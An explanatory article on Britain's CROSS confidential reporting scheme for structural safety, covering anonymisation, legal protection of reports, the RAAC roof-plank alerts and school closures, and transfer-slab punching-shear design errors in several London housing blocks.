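Ordinary structures can become unique as well, because details narrow the field by multiplication. Suppose that Britain had 10,000 houses with transfer slabs, spread evenly over 50 counties and 10 years of construction, and that one in 20 later needed a steel beam under the slab. If CROSS published the county, the year and the repair, the expected number of matching houses would be

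10,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 × 1/20 = 1

Without the county and the year, the number would be 500. The numbers are invented, but they show why editors cut details that look harmless on their own. NASA, which runs a similar scheme for American railways, removes dates and times or makes them vaguer for this reason.

The calculation applies only to people unconnected with the house. Anyone who worked on it will recognise a blockwork wall, a cracked slab and a new steel beam, and may be able to guess which of a handful of people wrote the report. They are also the people best placed to punish the reporter. Editing cannot fully prevent recognition without removing the technical content, so the reporter's final check is more important than its place at the end of the process suggests.

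If CROSS receives a report about a unique structure, it can describe the problem in more general terms or wait until the case is old before publishing. It can also combine reports. One item that Seymour lists draws on two submissions about poorly installed fire barriers, and a reader would struggle to tell which details came from which building. If CIRAS, the rail hotline, cannot guarantee confidentiality, it does not take the concern forward and tells the caller where else to report it.

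### When the missing detail is the lesson

A report of a design error usually still makes sense after names are removed. Livesey's *Safety Report Examples* describes a brick retaining wall, 1.8 metres high, that a designer had modelled as panels held rigidly on three sides. The design had movement joints every 4.5 metres, which leave the sides of each panel free to move. The designer had also assumed that the compacted fill under the foundation could bear 800 kN per square metre, far more than such ground normally can. Engineers need these figures to understand the mistakes, and Livesey could show them to an audience because they would not identify the wall.

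Faulty products are harder to warn about. If one manufacturer's fixing fails, the most useful thing to publish is the name of the fixing, but CROSS keeps that confidential and can describe the type of product instead. For example, reports about a fire in a block of flats led CROSS to warn about composite decking boards on shared access balconies. The owner of a similar block then knows to check the boards, but still has to find out whether their own are dangerous. Some owners will replace sound boards, and others will assume that the warning is about a different product.

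Vague descriptions also make it hard to judge how widely a lesson applies. The public account of the slab does not name the software, so readers cannot tell whether other programs convert walls in the same way. This matters little here, because the advice to check the result by hand applies to any program.

### Accounts that nobody investigates

CROSS does not investigate, so it may publish a plausible account that is wrong or incomplete. No member of the panel saw the slab. The claim that it had around half the necessary steel depends on the reporter's calculation, and the firm that designed the slab had no opportunity to reply, unless it was also the reporter's firm.

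Retelling a case can also remove its uncertainty. In the 2020 version, the panel wrote that a simple check of the model "appears not to have happened". Livesey's 2025 summary lists the lack of hand calculations and of any independent review among the errors that the report highlights. It also puts the steel at less than half of what the slab needed, while the 2020 version put it at around 50%. Livesey may know more than the scheme published, but the 2020 version does not mention who checked the design or how, so a reader cannot tell whether the checks were missing or done badly.

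This matters less for CROSS than it would for a court. Engineers can test the technical lesson themselves, because a stiff line on a slab will attract load in any model, whatever happened in one house. Statements about why people failed to notice are harder to test, so they deserve less trust.

### Urgent dangers

CROSS does not make the building safe while it processes a report. It does not appear to publish how long a report usually takes, but volunteers, lawyers and the reporter each have to find time to read it, and a prosecution could delay it further. In the house from Report 886, the wall had already cracked and the screed, which would add load to the slab, was due to be laid. If the engineers had written to CROSS and waited, the screed would have been laid long before their warning reached the profession.

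Engineers should report an urgent danger to the organisation responsible for the structure, and then to the regulator, before they write to CROSS. According to Designing Buildings, CROSS cannot give advice on urgent matters.

The local council is the right contact for a structure that might fall, and some councils take calls around the clock. LABC, which represents council building control teams, says that structures at imminent risk of collapse must be secured for public safety. If a structure is unstable but not immediately dangerous, the owner gets a reasonable time to remove the danger, and a magistrates' court can order the work if the owner does nothing.

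For higher-risk buildings, which in England are mainly residential blocks at least seven storeys or 18 metres tall, there is also a legal duty to report certain safety problems. The government's guidance *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports* requires the principal designer and principal contractor to notify the Building Safety Regulator of incidents or risks of structural failure or fire spread during building work. Once people live in the building, those accountable for it have this duty. Reporting to CROSS does not fulfil the duty, but someone can do so afterwards so that others learn of the problem.

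A reporter may describe an immediate danger to CROSS and then refuse to tell anyone else. The designated persons would know which building it was, but IStructE's guidance leaves it to the reporter to consider giving up confidentiality. Staff can press the reporter to call the council. If staff made the call themselves, they might save lives, but later reporters would have reason to doubt the promise of confidentiality. When a danger is widespread, CROSS can speed up its own work. It published Report 908, on weak concrete roof planks, early for this reason.

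### What CROSS keeps, and whether a court could demand it

CROSS initially holds the reporter's name and contact details, the original text and any attachments, but by the end of the process it needs only the published report and its categories. Staff discard the identifying details once the report is ready. The reporter has to approve the text first, so staff must keep the contact details at least until then. Every delay in the legal review therefore lengthens the period in which somebody could demand the reporter's name from CROSS.

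No British statute gives these records special protection. The *Building Safety Act 2022* deals with voluntary reporting in two sentences. One requires the regulator to arrange for somebody to run a system, and the other defines such a system as a way for people to volunteer building safety information. Neither makes the information secret or prevents its use in court.

The Building Safety Regulator promises that CROSS will share no personal data and that no enforcement action will result from a report. This is a policy, which a later regulator could change more easily than Parliament could change an Act. The Building Safety Act 2022 gives the regulator's authorised officers investigatory powers for some of its functions. It also allows the regulator and certain other bodies to exchange information without breaching a duty of confidence, so reporters' names are safest if the regulator never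 receives them.

A client suing over a defective slab might also want the original report. In England and Wales the relevant rule is *Orders for disclosure against a person not a party (2019)*. It lets a court order an outsider to a case to hand over documents if two conditions hold:

- the documents are likely to support the applicant's case or damage another party's;
- disclosure is necessary to deal with the claim fairly or to save costs.

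An engineer's frank account of a design error could easily meet the first condition, but the second is harder to satisfy. According to a 2024 High Court judgment, available from The National Archives, applications often fail on it because the applicant can get the documents or the information elsewhere. The client in a dispute over a slab could seek the drawings and computer model from the designers and have an expert measure the steel. This evidence would be better than a letter to CROSS, and the reporter's identity would rarely affect whether the design was negligent.

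CROSS could also object that the documents are confidential. Littleton Chambers, a group of barristers, notes that the rule allows such objections, but the judge would decide whether to uphold one. If CROSS had already destroyed the documents in the normal course of its work, it could only reply that it no longer had them. A court would take a very different view if staff deleted them after hearing that a claimant wanted them.

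Certain patient safety records in American hospitals have stronger protection than CROSS reports. A federal statute, reproduced on govinfo, makes them confidential regardless of any other federal, state or local law, with some exceptions. One exception allows disclosure in a criminal case after a judge has examined the material in private. CROSS relies instead on holding names for as short a time as it can.

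## Safety alerts and the case of the weak concrete roofs

A safety report covers a single case, but when CROSS considers a danger serious or widespread, it can issue a separate safety alert. According to IStructE, a trend in the reports or an incident that is already public can prompt an alert.

CROSS bases its alerts on evidence from several places and writes them for the people who may need to act, many of whom are not engineers. SCOSS, which wrote the alerts before the 2021 merger, issued one after an inquiry into school buildings in Edinburgh, where masonry had collapsed one morning in 2016 before any pupils arrived. CROSS's *2018 Florida bridge collapse* (2024) draws lessons from a footbridge that fell onto a busy road during construction and killed people. Other alerts cover car park fires and glass balustrades.

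Anyone can read an alert for free on the website, and subscribers receive it by email, but nobody has to follow it. SCOSS's *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (2019), the alert about weak concrete roofs, ends with a notice that it is not professional advice and that SCOSS accepts no liability for its use. When an MP asked about these roofs, a minister replied that building owners were responsible for responding to safety alerts, and that councils "are advised to follow available professional guidance". The answer appears on Parallel Parliament, a website that republishes parliamentary questions.

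English hospitals also receive a stronger kind of alert, the National Patient Safety Alert. Each one lists actions that an organisation must complete by a set deadline, with senior staff overseeing the work, according to *Safety communications concerning medicines, medical devices and other healthcare products*, a guide from the medicines regulator, MHRA. CROSS is not a regulator and cannot set such deadlines.

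### Early warnings about RAAC

Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete, or RAAC, contains no gravel. Manufacturers mixed fine material with chemicals that filled it with gas bubbles, then hardened it with heat. According to CROSS's *Report 1224*, RAAC typically weighs 20% to 30% as much as ordinary structural concrete and has 10% to 20% of its compressive strength. British builders used it mainly as planks for flat roofs. The surveyor Trevor Rushton writes that manufacturers probably sold most of their floor and roof panels between 1963 and 1968. According to the Built Environment Journal, production in Britain stopped in 1982 because of concerns about durability.

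The first signs of trouble were planks that sagged and cracked. Currie and Matthews (1996) reported both problems in *Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete planks designed before 1980*, a paper from the research organisation BRE, and found that the steel in some planks had begun to rust. They suggested that owners inspect roofs designed before 1980, but had so far found no evidence that the planks were a hazard to people in the buildings.

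SCOSS warned about RAAC in its two-yearly report of 1999 and put the material's life at 30 years. It relied on BRE's investigations, which had found deteriorating roofs but no danger to users. By SCOSS's figure, planks from the peak years of 1963 to 1968 had reached the end of their lives between 1993 and 1998, before the report came out.

BRE returned to the subject in 2002. In *Reinforced autoclaved aerated concrete panels*, Matthews, Narayanan and Goodier (2002) tested roof panels against new European design guidance. A longer BRE study with the same title (2002) included tests on panels that had spent about 20 years in the roofs of a school and a housing development.

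An owner who read this work could reasonably think that a bad roof would sag for years before it became dangerous. Some owners replaced their planks or added supports under them. Nobody kept a national list of the buildings that still had the planks.

### The collapse at Singlewell Primary School

In July 2018, part of the roof of Singlewell Primary School in Gravesend, Kent, collapsed over a weekend, when the building was empty. According to Schools Week's *The ticking time bomb leaving schools liable to collapse*, the roof gave way above the staff room, and signs of stress had appeared only 24 hours earlier. Kent's council wrote to warn other councils.

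Late that year the Department for Education and the Local Government Association, which represents councils, contacted every owner of a school building. They advised owners to check urgently for RAAC in roofs, floors, walls and cladding, according to *Foundations of Learning* (2026), a report by MPs on the Education Committee. SCOSS issued its alert in May 2019, about ten months after the collapse.

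At Singlewell there were cracks near a support, and the main steel bars had possibly stopped short of it. These details matter because a plank can fail in two quite different ways. If a plank spans *L* metres between two walls and carries a load of *w* kilonewtons on each metre, then

bending moment in the middle = *wL*²/8

shear force at each support = *wL*/2

Bending stretches the underside of the plank, most in the middle, and the steel bars resist this stretching. Overloaded bars usually stretch before they break, so the plank sags and cracks where people can see it. Shear, the tendency of the load to slice the plank off at its supports, produces a diagonal crack near the end. The bars can hold the two sides of the crack together only if they cross it and are firmly anchored beyond it. If they stop short, the weak concrete carries the force alone and can break without warning.

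RAAC also bonds poorly with steel, so the main bars depend on short crossbars to anchor them. Manufacturers normally placed these crossbars closer together towards the ends of a plank. Builders occasionally used planks that had been cut to length, and a cut could remove the end with the most crossbars.

SCOSS noted two other possible causes. The school had recently resurfaced the roof, and the weather was hot. SCOSS could not tell how much either had contributed.

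The collapse changed what surveyors thought they should look for. They had treated sagging and cracks across the plank as the main warning signs, but *Identifying problematic RAAC planks* (Rushton, 2019) told them that sudden failure was a much more serious risk.

### How to check a roof

SCOSS addressed the alert first to the owners of schools and similar buildings with flat roofs from the 1960s to the 1980s. It asked them to search their construction records, find out whether similar buildings nearby had RAAC, and have any doubtful roof inspected. It also listed warning signs.

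| Warning sign | Threshold in the alert | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Sagging | More than 1/100 of the span, or 50 mm on a 5-metre plank | The plank has lost stiffness, and rain can collect in the dip |
| Short bearings | Less than 40 mm of plank resting on the support | The steel has little room to reach the support, and a small movement could dislodge the plank |
| Damage near a support | Significant cracking | The plank may be failing in shear |
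| Resurfacing | Any since construction, especially if heavier or newly black | The new surface may add weight or absorb more heat |
| Water | Significant ponding, or any leak, past or present | Water adds weight and rusts the steel |

Engineers were to begin measuring earlier, once a plank had sagged by 1/200 of its span or sat 20 mm lower than its neighbour.

Ponding is more dangerous on RAAC than on a heavier roof. Water 100 mm deep weighs 100 kilograms per square metre. At the typical weights CROSS gives, a RAAC plank 150 mm thick would weigh roughly 70 to 110 kilograms per square metre, so the water held by a blocked gutter could weigh about as much as the plank itself. The extra load makes the plank sag further, which lets more water collect.

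Sagging is a poor guide to the risk of shear failure, however. A plank whose bars stop short of the support may look almost flat until it breaks. SCOSS therefore told engineers to work out how a roof could collapse before assuming it would give warning. It also recommended checking the crossbars with a covermeter, which detects steel inside concrete. A specialist is needed to find out where the bars end, although a caretaker can spot puddles or ceiling stains.

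### The engineer who had seen it before

In 2017, the year before Singlewell, a structural engineer investigated a RAAC roof that had collapsed over an empty classroom in another school. The engineer told CROSS about it only after reading the 2019 alert, and CROSS published the account as Report 908 in *Failure of RAAC planks in schools*.

The engineer concluded that the roof had failed in shear. The school had made structural alterations that left too little of the planks resting on their supports. Blocked gutters then let water build up quickly during a storm. A survey of the rest of the school found many more developing defects. In 2019 the engineer investigated a second school, where a plank had partly failed and old leaks had rusted the steel. By then the engineer was often finding RAAC in school roofs, and many of the schools did not know they had it.

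CROSS had been taking reports for 12 years when the first of these roofs fell. The engineer did not write to CROSS in 2017, so the panel had no chance to consider an alert then. A report could have allowed it to warn readers about sudden failure at the supports while the published guidance still focused on sagging. However, one report might not have led to an alert, and a warning might not have reached Singlewell in time.

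Report 908 does not give the engineer's reason for waiting. The engineer may have feared a client's reaction, but CROSS offered the same confidentiality before the alert as after it, so a lower risk of exposure cannot explain the later decision to report. More probably, the alert made the report seem worth writing. In 2017 the collapse could have seemed to be the result of a botched alteration and neglected gutters at one school. Two years later the engineer knew of a similar case and that SCOSS was interested.

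Several other people sent in reports about RAAC after the alert, and these reports now make up much of the public evidence on how the material fails. For HSE's *Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) in England* (2025), the engineering consultancy WSP compiled a table of four known failures from CROSS publications, two from Report 908 and two from the alert. One of the four was damage to planks in a shop, without a collapse. WSP found no direct evidence of any collapse before 2017, although SCOSS had written of many "failures" in the 1980s. Some of those may have been planks that sagged too far but did not fall. WSP also suggested that people had no way to report early collapses, but that cannot fully explain the lack of evidence for the years after 2005.

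### From the alert to the school closures

Other large owners acted on the alert. The Ministry of Defence issued its own version in 2019. NHSScotland Assure's *RAAC in NHS Estate* (2025) cites the SCOSS alert as the background to a programme that found RAAC in many Scottish health boards' buildings. In England, health service managers ordered the removal of all RAAC planks by 2030, according to Operations Engineer's *Safety fears over RAAC*.

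The Institution of Structural Engineers set up a study group because of the alert and the reports to CROSS, according to a statement repeated by the contractor Morgan Sindall (2023). The group's first report covered the strength of RAAC, its reinforcement and possible repairs. By February 2022 the institution had published guidance on investigating and assessing RAAC planks.

A later report revealed a mistake in the alert. SCOSS had told owners to look at flat roofs and said that buildings from before the 1960s or after the 1980s were unlikely to be affected. CROSS's *RAAC planks found on pitched roof of 1990s hospital building* (2022) described a building that met neither criterion. An owner who followed the alert closely could have ruled out that hospital without having its roof inspected.

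The Department for Education moved more slowly than its first letter suggested. It added RAAC to a national survey of school buildings in February 2021, nearly two years after the alert. It published a guide to identifying the material a year later, and in March 2022 sent a questionnaire to the councils and trusts responsible for schools. That September, the Office of Government Property told property managers across government that RAAC was "life-expired and liable to collapse". In its annual report in December, the education department rated the risk of a collapse at some schools "Crisis - Likely, or Critical - Very Likely".

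During this period the department told schools to vacate rooms only where inspectors had graded the planks critical. At the end of July 2023 a plank failed at a British school outside England. (The MPs' report gives the year as 2018, but its sequence of events suggests 2023.) The plank wedged in place instead of falling, so the department's experts could spend two days examining it. They concluded that an inspector would not have graded it critical before it failed.

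Two more failures followed in August, one in a commercial building and one in an English school. The school's panel had also been graded non-critical, according to KHL's *Three failures of RAAC concrete in UK schools prompted government action*. On 31 August, days before the start of term, the department told schools to vacate every space with confirmed RAAC unless they had already made it safe. Nineteen schools delayed the start of term, and four moved all teaching online.

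By February 2024 the department had confirmed RAAC at 234 schools and colleges, about 1% of the total. The count later rose to 237. The government plans to rebuild 123 of them, is paying for smaller removal works at 108 and has made other arrangements for six. By February 2026, 71 schools and colleges were permanently free of RAAC, according to the government's response to the Education Committee. Hospitals also have RAAC, and the Department for Education announced in September 2025 that seven had removed all of it.

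Rebuilding has taken the longest. *The four-year journey of the first RAAC school rebuild* (Dyson, May 2026) reported that St John's Catholic Primary in Rickmansworth, which had to close in February 2022, was the first RAAC school to be fully rebuilt. *In delivery?* (Dyson, October 2026) found that 100 RAAC schools were still waiting for work to begin.

The government has promised that by 2029 the schools it is substantially rebuilding will be "in delivery" and all other schools will be free of RAAC. "In delivery" does not seem to require builders on site. In September 2025 the education department counted 71 RAAC schools as being in the process of rebuilding, but if 100 of the 123 were still waiting a year later, work can have started at only about 23.

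### Whether the alert worked

The alert prompted new reports, which helped to bring about guidance that engineers now use. In August 2024, 12 long roof panels fell in a privately owned building. Nobody was hurt, because an engineer using the institution's risk classification had already rated the planks a critical risk and the area was empty, according to NHS National Services Scotland. The engineer behind Report 908 responded to the alert, and the institution gave the alert as a reason for forming the study group, although the 2018 collapse and the official letter might have led to similar guidance without SCOSS.

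The case against the alert is that four years passed before the government closed the affected rooms. WSP's figures give a rough idea of the risk people ran in that time. It estimated that England had between 1.3 million and 4.4 million RAAC panels, with a middle estimate of 2.5 million, and that the public heard of about one collapse a year. At that rate, it put the chance of somebody being under a falling panel at about 7.5% a year. Over four years the chance would be

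1 − (1 − 0.075)⁴ ≈ 27%

This estimate covers all kinds of building, not only schools, and ignores any props or closures. WSP thought the true rate of collapse was probably higher, because some collapses go unreported. In its worst case, the chance of a panel collapsing on someone was 49% a year, and the chance of four years passing without this happening would have been about one in 15. WSP found no record of a panel collapsing on anybody, so the worst case is probably too pessimistic.

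Whether the alert is to blame for the delay depends on what SCOSS recommended. For planks installed before 1980, it recommended "that consideration is given to their replacement", but accepted that regular inspection might be enough for some roofs. A school that inspected its planks, found them in good condition and kept its classrooms open was following the alert. Schools Week later reported that SCOSS had recommended replacing all pre-1980 planks, and the MPs attributed the same advice to CROSS.

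The department's policy of grading planks was therefore compatible with the alert, but it did not account for part of the evidence. SCOSS had stressed that the 2018 roof fell with very little noticeable warning, and that the only protection was to know that the planks could resist shear. Inspectors cannot tell that by looking at a ceiling. A careful reader of the 2019 text could have found this weakness in visual grading, which the failures of 2023 confirmed. SCOSS could have made it much harder to miss by stating plainly that a plank in good visible condition might still collapse.

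Clearer wording would not have told owners which roofs contained RAAC. Only about one school in a hundred had it, many did not know, and their records were poor. WSP considers identification the most effective way to reduce the risk, but the department left this work until 2021. SCOSS had pointed out that no central register existed, but it lacked the staff and authority to create one.

Compulsion helps with this kind of search, though it does not guarantee speed. *Failure of Reinforced Autoclaved Aerated Concrete (RAAC) Planks* (Simmons, 2023), a revised alert for the Ministry of Defence, was mandatory across the ministry. It required maintenance contractors to list confirmed, suspected and cleared buildings by 30 July 2023 and to report on inspections and repairs by 1 December. The ministry was still compiling lists four years after its first alert, partly because the known range of construction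 dates had widened. But it would learn who had not replied, whereas SCOSS could not tell which schools had read its alert.

The education department has since built an online service, Manage Your Education Estate, through which it intends to send alerts quickly. In 2026 the MPs recommended compulsory surveys of riskier types of school building at least every three to five years. The government accepted this only in part. It expects those responsible for schools to keep their surveys up to date, but has not set how often they must carry them out. From autumn 2026 it will ask them to confirm each year that they meet its standards.

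The RAAC case is a less impressive example of confidential reporting than of issuing alerts. A public collapse prompted the 2019 alert. The only private information SCOSS cited from before publication was the damage to the shop roof, which it heard about in early 2019, after the school had collapsed. Reports may also have stopped again. WSP, using information up to March 2024, noted that nobody had reported a RAAC collapse to CROSS since 2019, a period that includes the failures that closed the schools.

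## Transfer slabs: a design error repeated across many buildings

RAAC was a weak material, but a wrong calculation can make a building unsafe even when its materials are good. If engineers in many offices have learned the same wrong calculation, they can repeat it for years without anyone noticing a pattern. Report 1301 describes such an error in transfer slabs, the type of floor involved in Report 886.

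British developers have used transfer slabs widely since about 2000. The closely spaced columns of a block of flats would obstruct a shop or car park at ground level, so the designer puts the ground-level columns elsewhere and relies on the slab to carry the load across to them. According to IStructE's slides *Design and assessment of reinforced concrete Transfer Slabs* (2026), a flat slab is cheaper and quicker to build than one with beams, and modern software let designers attempt complicated layouts. Transfer slabs are common in hotels and in mixed-use blocks of five to 20 storeys.

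### The mistake in Report 1301

The reporter worked for a firm that peer reviews other engineers' designs. According to the account in Building Engineer, the firm had seen designers model a transfer slab with finite element software to find how much the slab would bend and how much load each supporting column would carry. The designers then put the column loads into a spreadsheet to check whether a column could punch through the slab. The spreadsheet was meant for ordinary floors with an evenly spread load, and it did not account for another column standing on the slab a metre or two away.

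Here the designers put results from a computer model into an unsuitable formula, whereas in Report 886 the model itself gave the wrong answer. The CROSS panel noted that finite element analysis may well be the best way to find how the load spreads around a column, so the designers may already have had the software they needed to see the problem.

The reporter thought the designers did not understand the limits of the code rules they were using. This is a reviewer's inference, since the report contains no account from a designer who made the mistake. The proposed remedies were to teach the subject at university and to state in the codes that the usual check does not suit transfer slabs.

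### Punching shear and the usual check

Punching shear is a failure in which a column breaks through a slab, like a pen pushed through paper. It can happen with little warning. In 1997, a 120-tonne section of the top floor of the Pipers Row car park fell suddenly while the building was empty, according to Apps's article *Transfer slabs* in the magazine Inside Housing. That floor was not a transfer slab, and water and frost had weakened its concrete.

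Engineers usually check for punching shear with the formula

*v* = *βV* / (*ud*)

where

- *V* is the force passing between the column and the slab;
- *d* is the effective depth of the slab, measured from one face to the main steel bars near the other;
- *u* is the length of the control perimeter, an imaginary line around the column at a distance of 2*d* from its faces;
- *β* is a factor slightly above 1 that allows for some unevenness in the load, typically 1.15 for a column inside the building;
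- *v* is the resulting shear stress, which the engineer compares with the stress the slab can resist.

Dividing by *u* spreads the force around the whole perimeter. This is reasonable for an ordinary floor, where load reaches the column from every side.

For illustration, take a column 500 mm square that carries 2,000 kN, about 200 tonnes, under a slab with an effective depth of 450 mm. The perimeter consists of four straight sides and four quarter-circles with a radius of 900 mm:

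*u* = 4 × 500 + 2π × 900 ≈ 7,655 mm

*v* = 1.15 × 2,000,000 / (7,655 × 450) ≈ 0.67 MPa

Now suppose that another column stands on the slab nearby, and that 70% of the load crosses the third of the perimeter facing it. The calculation now includes the unevenness directly, so it does not need *β*:

*v* = 0.7 × 2,000,000 / (7,655/3 × 450) ≈ 1.22 MPa

The stress between the columns is therefore 1.8 times the figure from the usual check. Under Eurocode 2, the European code for concrete design, a slab of this depth with 1% steel and fairly strong concrete can resist about 0.68 MPa without shear reinforcement. A designer who used the spreadsheet would find that the slab just passed and might leave that reinforcement out.

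The 70% figure is invented, and the real share depends on the layout. An overstressed part of a slab can pass some load to the parts around it. Designers also increase the expected loads by 35% to 50% and divide the concrete's strength by 1.5, which together give a margin of about two. A slab with this error could therefore stand for years, although it would be much closer to failure than its designer believed.

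### Checking columns that are close together

In November 2024, the Institution of Structural Engineers published guidance on designing transfer slabs. The right check depends on the clear gap between the upper and lower columns, measured on plan.

| Gap between columns | Gap if *d* = 450 mm | Check |
|---|---|---|
| More than 4*d* | More than 1.8 m | Assess each column separately |
| 1.5*d* to 4*d* | 675 mm to 1.8 m | Draw smaller perimeters that meet halfway, and check the peak force there |
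| Less than 1.5*d* | Less than 675 mm | Treat the concrete as a sloping strut held in place by steel ties |
| Columns partly overlap | None | Analyse the direct compression between them |

The guidance gives methods for the two wider gaps and refers engineers elsewhere for the others. If the gap in the illustration were 1.2 metres, an engineer following the new method could average the force over at most 1.2 metres of the smaller perimeter, around the peak, whereas the usual formula averages it over nearly 7.7 metres.

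IStructE also gives a rule of thumb for early planning of slabs with closely offset columns. For an upper column carrying 2,000 kN, it suggests an effective depth of 650 mm, compared with 450 mm in the illustration.

The figure for *V* may also be wrong. A three-dimensional model of a whole building can underestimate the load that reaches the transfer slab if the modelled floors above act together and bridge over the slab as it sags, much as the imaginary beam did in Report 886. In the illustration, if the model gave only 80% of the true load, the stress between the columns would be about 2.3 times the calculated figure, which is more than the safety margin.

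### Stratford Halo

Stratford Halo is an estate in east London owned by the housing association Notting Hill Genesis. The engineering firm URS designed its structure, and the consultancy AECOM bought URS in 2014. AECOM later began a desk review of old URS designs. It contacted Notting Hill Genesis in January 2025, according to the association's *Opal, Ruby and Amber Court Residents’ Meeting* (2026), but in February according to its *Stratford Halo Resident Q&A* (2026).

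Workers then exposed parts of the concrete so engineers could look for damage. The owner arranged for strain gauges and twice-weekly inspections, and the original designers advised for months that residents could safely stay. In November the owner moved everyone out of one block, Sapphire Court, at a few hours' notice.

AECOM had begun to design steel props for three other blocks, Opal, Ruby and Amber Courts, but by December 2025 nobody had agreed when work would start. The owner's advisers, Pell Frischmann, could no longer support the designers' assurances. They judged that staying in the buildings carried a "very high (unacceptable) risk", and the owner asked the residents to leave. The monitoring had not shown any change in the buildings' behaviour.

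Pell Frischmann found many places in these three blocks where the structure fell short of accepted minimum standards, and listed punching shear among its concerns. It blamed the original designers' decisions about "geometry and materiality" and thought nearby construction work was highly unlikely to be the cause. These findings do not establish whether the designers made the mistake described in Report 1301, underestimated the loads, or made the slab too thin for some other reason. The designers gave the owner their analysis on a legally privileged basis, so the public cannot check which error they made.

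Sapphire Court has different problems on several floors, and they do not all involve transfer slabs. Apps reports cracks around slab edges and a lack of reinforcement at the tops of columns. The engineers had not finished investigating when the owner answered residents' questions in January 2026.

### Wotton Court and Royal Gateway

In April 2025, people noticed cracks near some of the supporting columns at Wotton Court, a 12-storey block in east London built in about 2000. Residents had to leave at short notice on 10 May. Leaseholders then asked a tribunal to order repairs.

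The managing company, FirstPort, accepted that the building was defective. Its engineers described a ring of cracks around two columns and thought punching shear "highly likely", but they could not identify its cause because they lacked technical information about the structure. They wanted to install props before opening up the concrete. The props had to stand in two flats at the bottom of the building, and FirstPort had not agreed terms with the leaseholders there.

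The First-tier Tribunal (2025) gave FirstPort nine months to repair the damage and its cause, and ordered a survey of the whole building to identify the cause. The decision therefore supports punching shear as the probable type of failure, but not any particular design error.

The newest case is Royal Gateway, a group of five towers in Canning Town, also in east London. Engineers were preparing safety cases, the documents in which those responsible for tall residential buildings explain how they manage fire and structural risks. *The transfer slab crisis deepens* (Apps, 2026) reports that the engineers became concerned about the transfer slabs when they read the drawings. They visited on 21 October 2026 and found one slab visibly sagging and cracking.

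Two days later, more than 200 households had been told to leave the three towers on that slab. Another 100 households had to leave the other two towers on 2 November. Inside Housing's *Royal Gateway transfer slab emergency evacuation* reports that the engineers believed there was an imminent risk to life. Even so, some residents were living in the towers again by mid-November. The developer, Galliard Homes, had offered to refund reasonable housing costs but had not yet paid anyone, according to Inside Housing's *Residents still living in blocks with ‘imminent risk to life’*.

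The Housing, Communities and Local Government Committee's *Building safety and developer accountability* (2026) announces that MPs will question Galliard's leaders on 8 December. The investigation into the defects is continuing. The sagging and cracks show that the slab was in distress, but nobody has yet published an explanation.

### What the report changed

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 November 2024 | IStructE announces guidance on new transfer slabs |
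| December 2024 | CROSS publishes Report 1301 |
| January or February 2025 | AECOM contacts the owner of Stratford Halo |
| 10 May 2025 | Residents leave Wotton Court |
| November and December 2025 | The owner of Stratford Halo asks residents of four blocks to leave |
| 19 December 2025 | The tribunal orders repairs at Wotton Court, and the Building Safety Regulator issues a notice about transfer slabs |
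| July 2026 | The regulator publishes advice for residents, and IStructE updates its own advice |
| October and November 2026 | Residents of Royal Gateway have to leave |
| Spring or summer 2027 | IStructE expects to publish guidance on existing slabs |

The publication of Report 1301 could not have prompted the guidance, because the panel's comments in the report already refer readers to it. CROSS may have received the report some time earlier, and IStructE's slides list the report among the documents that highlighted the problem. But IStructE had other ways to learn of the problem. IStructE's *Critical structural safety guidance issued* (2024) lists AECOM, Imperial College London and The Concrete Centre, an industry body, among those who created the guide.

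AECOM's part in the guide also means some of its engineers knew about the difficulty before CROSS published anything about it. AECOM told Apps it had reviewed the Stratford design because of its commitment to health and safety and in light of the Building Safety Act. URS's work was already under scrutiny because of structural problems in buildings it had designed for another developer, Barratt Homes. Visible cracks alerted people to the problem at Wotton Court.

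The report may have had more influence on the regulator. Rushton (2026) writes in *What you need to know about reinforced concrete transfer slabs* that the December 2025 notice followed concerns from CROSS. However, the notice came a year after the report, and during that year residents had left Wotton Court and Notting Hill Genesis had been telling the regulator about Stratford Halo. Apps attributes the notice to private discussions after the institution's guidance. CROSS was probably one of several influences.

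Royal Gateway is harder to judge. Its engineers were doing work the law required, but after nearly two years of warnings they had good reason to look closely at a transfer slab on a drawing. They have not said publicly whether the warnings influenced them.

Report 1301 added a specific example to the guidance. It described a particular misuse of one kind of spreadsheet, which designers could recognise in their own work and stop, whereas the guide's announcement mentioned only a general lack of understanding and consistency. IStructE's magazine reprinted the report in May 2025 as CROSS's *Punching shear assessments of flat slabs supporting out of line columns* (2025). Nobody can count the designs that engineers corrected after reading it, because corrections made on drawings don't get news coverage.

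### Advice for existing buildings

The regulator's 2025 notice told owners to find out whether their buildings had a transfer slab and to seek advice from a competent structural engineer. The Building Safety Regulator's *Transfer slabs, a residents' guide* (2026) says that most such slabs are likely to be adequate if properly maintained. By July 2026 a small number of British buildings had shown signs of local distress and needed urgent work, but the regulator knew of no collapse in the UK from this cause. The regulator asks residents to look for cracks in the slab or in nearby walls and columns, and for sticking doors on the floor above.

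These signs are useful but incomplete, as they were for RAAC. A suspended ceiling can hide cracks, and many cracks in concrete are harmless. Andrew Lawrence of the engineering consultancy Arup told Apps that visual checks alone were unlikely to identify the risk. Drawings are more useful because they may show how thick the slab is and whether it contains shear links, steel bars that tie its top and bottom together. Engineers find it hard to check for these links once the concrete has set.

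IStructE has not been consistent about what engineers should do until 2027. Its slides say that engineers can use the 2024 guide to assess existing slabs. IStructE's *Design and assessment of reinforced concrete Transfer Slabs, July 2026* (2026), a set of questions and answers from the same month, says that the guide is not intended to cover existing structures. The two statements are compatible if engineers use the guide's calculations but judge the results case by case, since an older slab can fail a check under the new method and still be safe enough. An owner without an engineer would struggle to work that out.

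### Why peer reviewers notice shared errors

An engineer who misuses the spreadsheet does not know there is anything to report. Colleagues who use the same spreadsheet will get the same answer when they check the design, and may take the agreement as confirmation. A reviewer from another firm may use a different method and notice the difference.

Reviewers can also tell a pattern from a single lapse. Suppose that one design in five contains the mistake, and that a reviewer checks 20 designs from different firms. The chance of finding it at least twice is

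1 − 0.8²⁰ − 20 × 0.2 × 0.8¹⁹ ≈ 93%

An engineer who sees only one firm's designs might find the mistake in all of them or in none, and either way would learn little about the rest of the industry. The person who submitted Report 1301 said they wrote to CROSS because they suspected the problem was industry-wide.

A report based on several designs is also harder to trace to its author than a report about one cracked slab, so a reviewer takes less risk by submitting it.

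Report 1301 does not give the number of designs the firm reviewed or the number that contained the error, so nobody can use it to estimate how many buildings are affected. Reviewers also see only the projects that someone pays them to check, and these may be unusually complex or already have problems.

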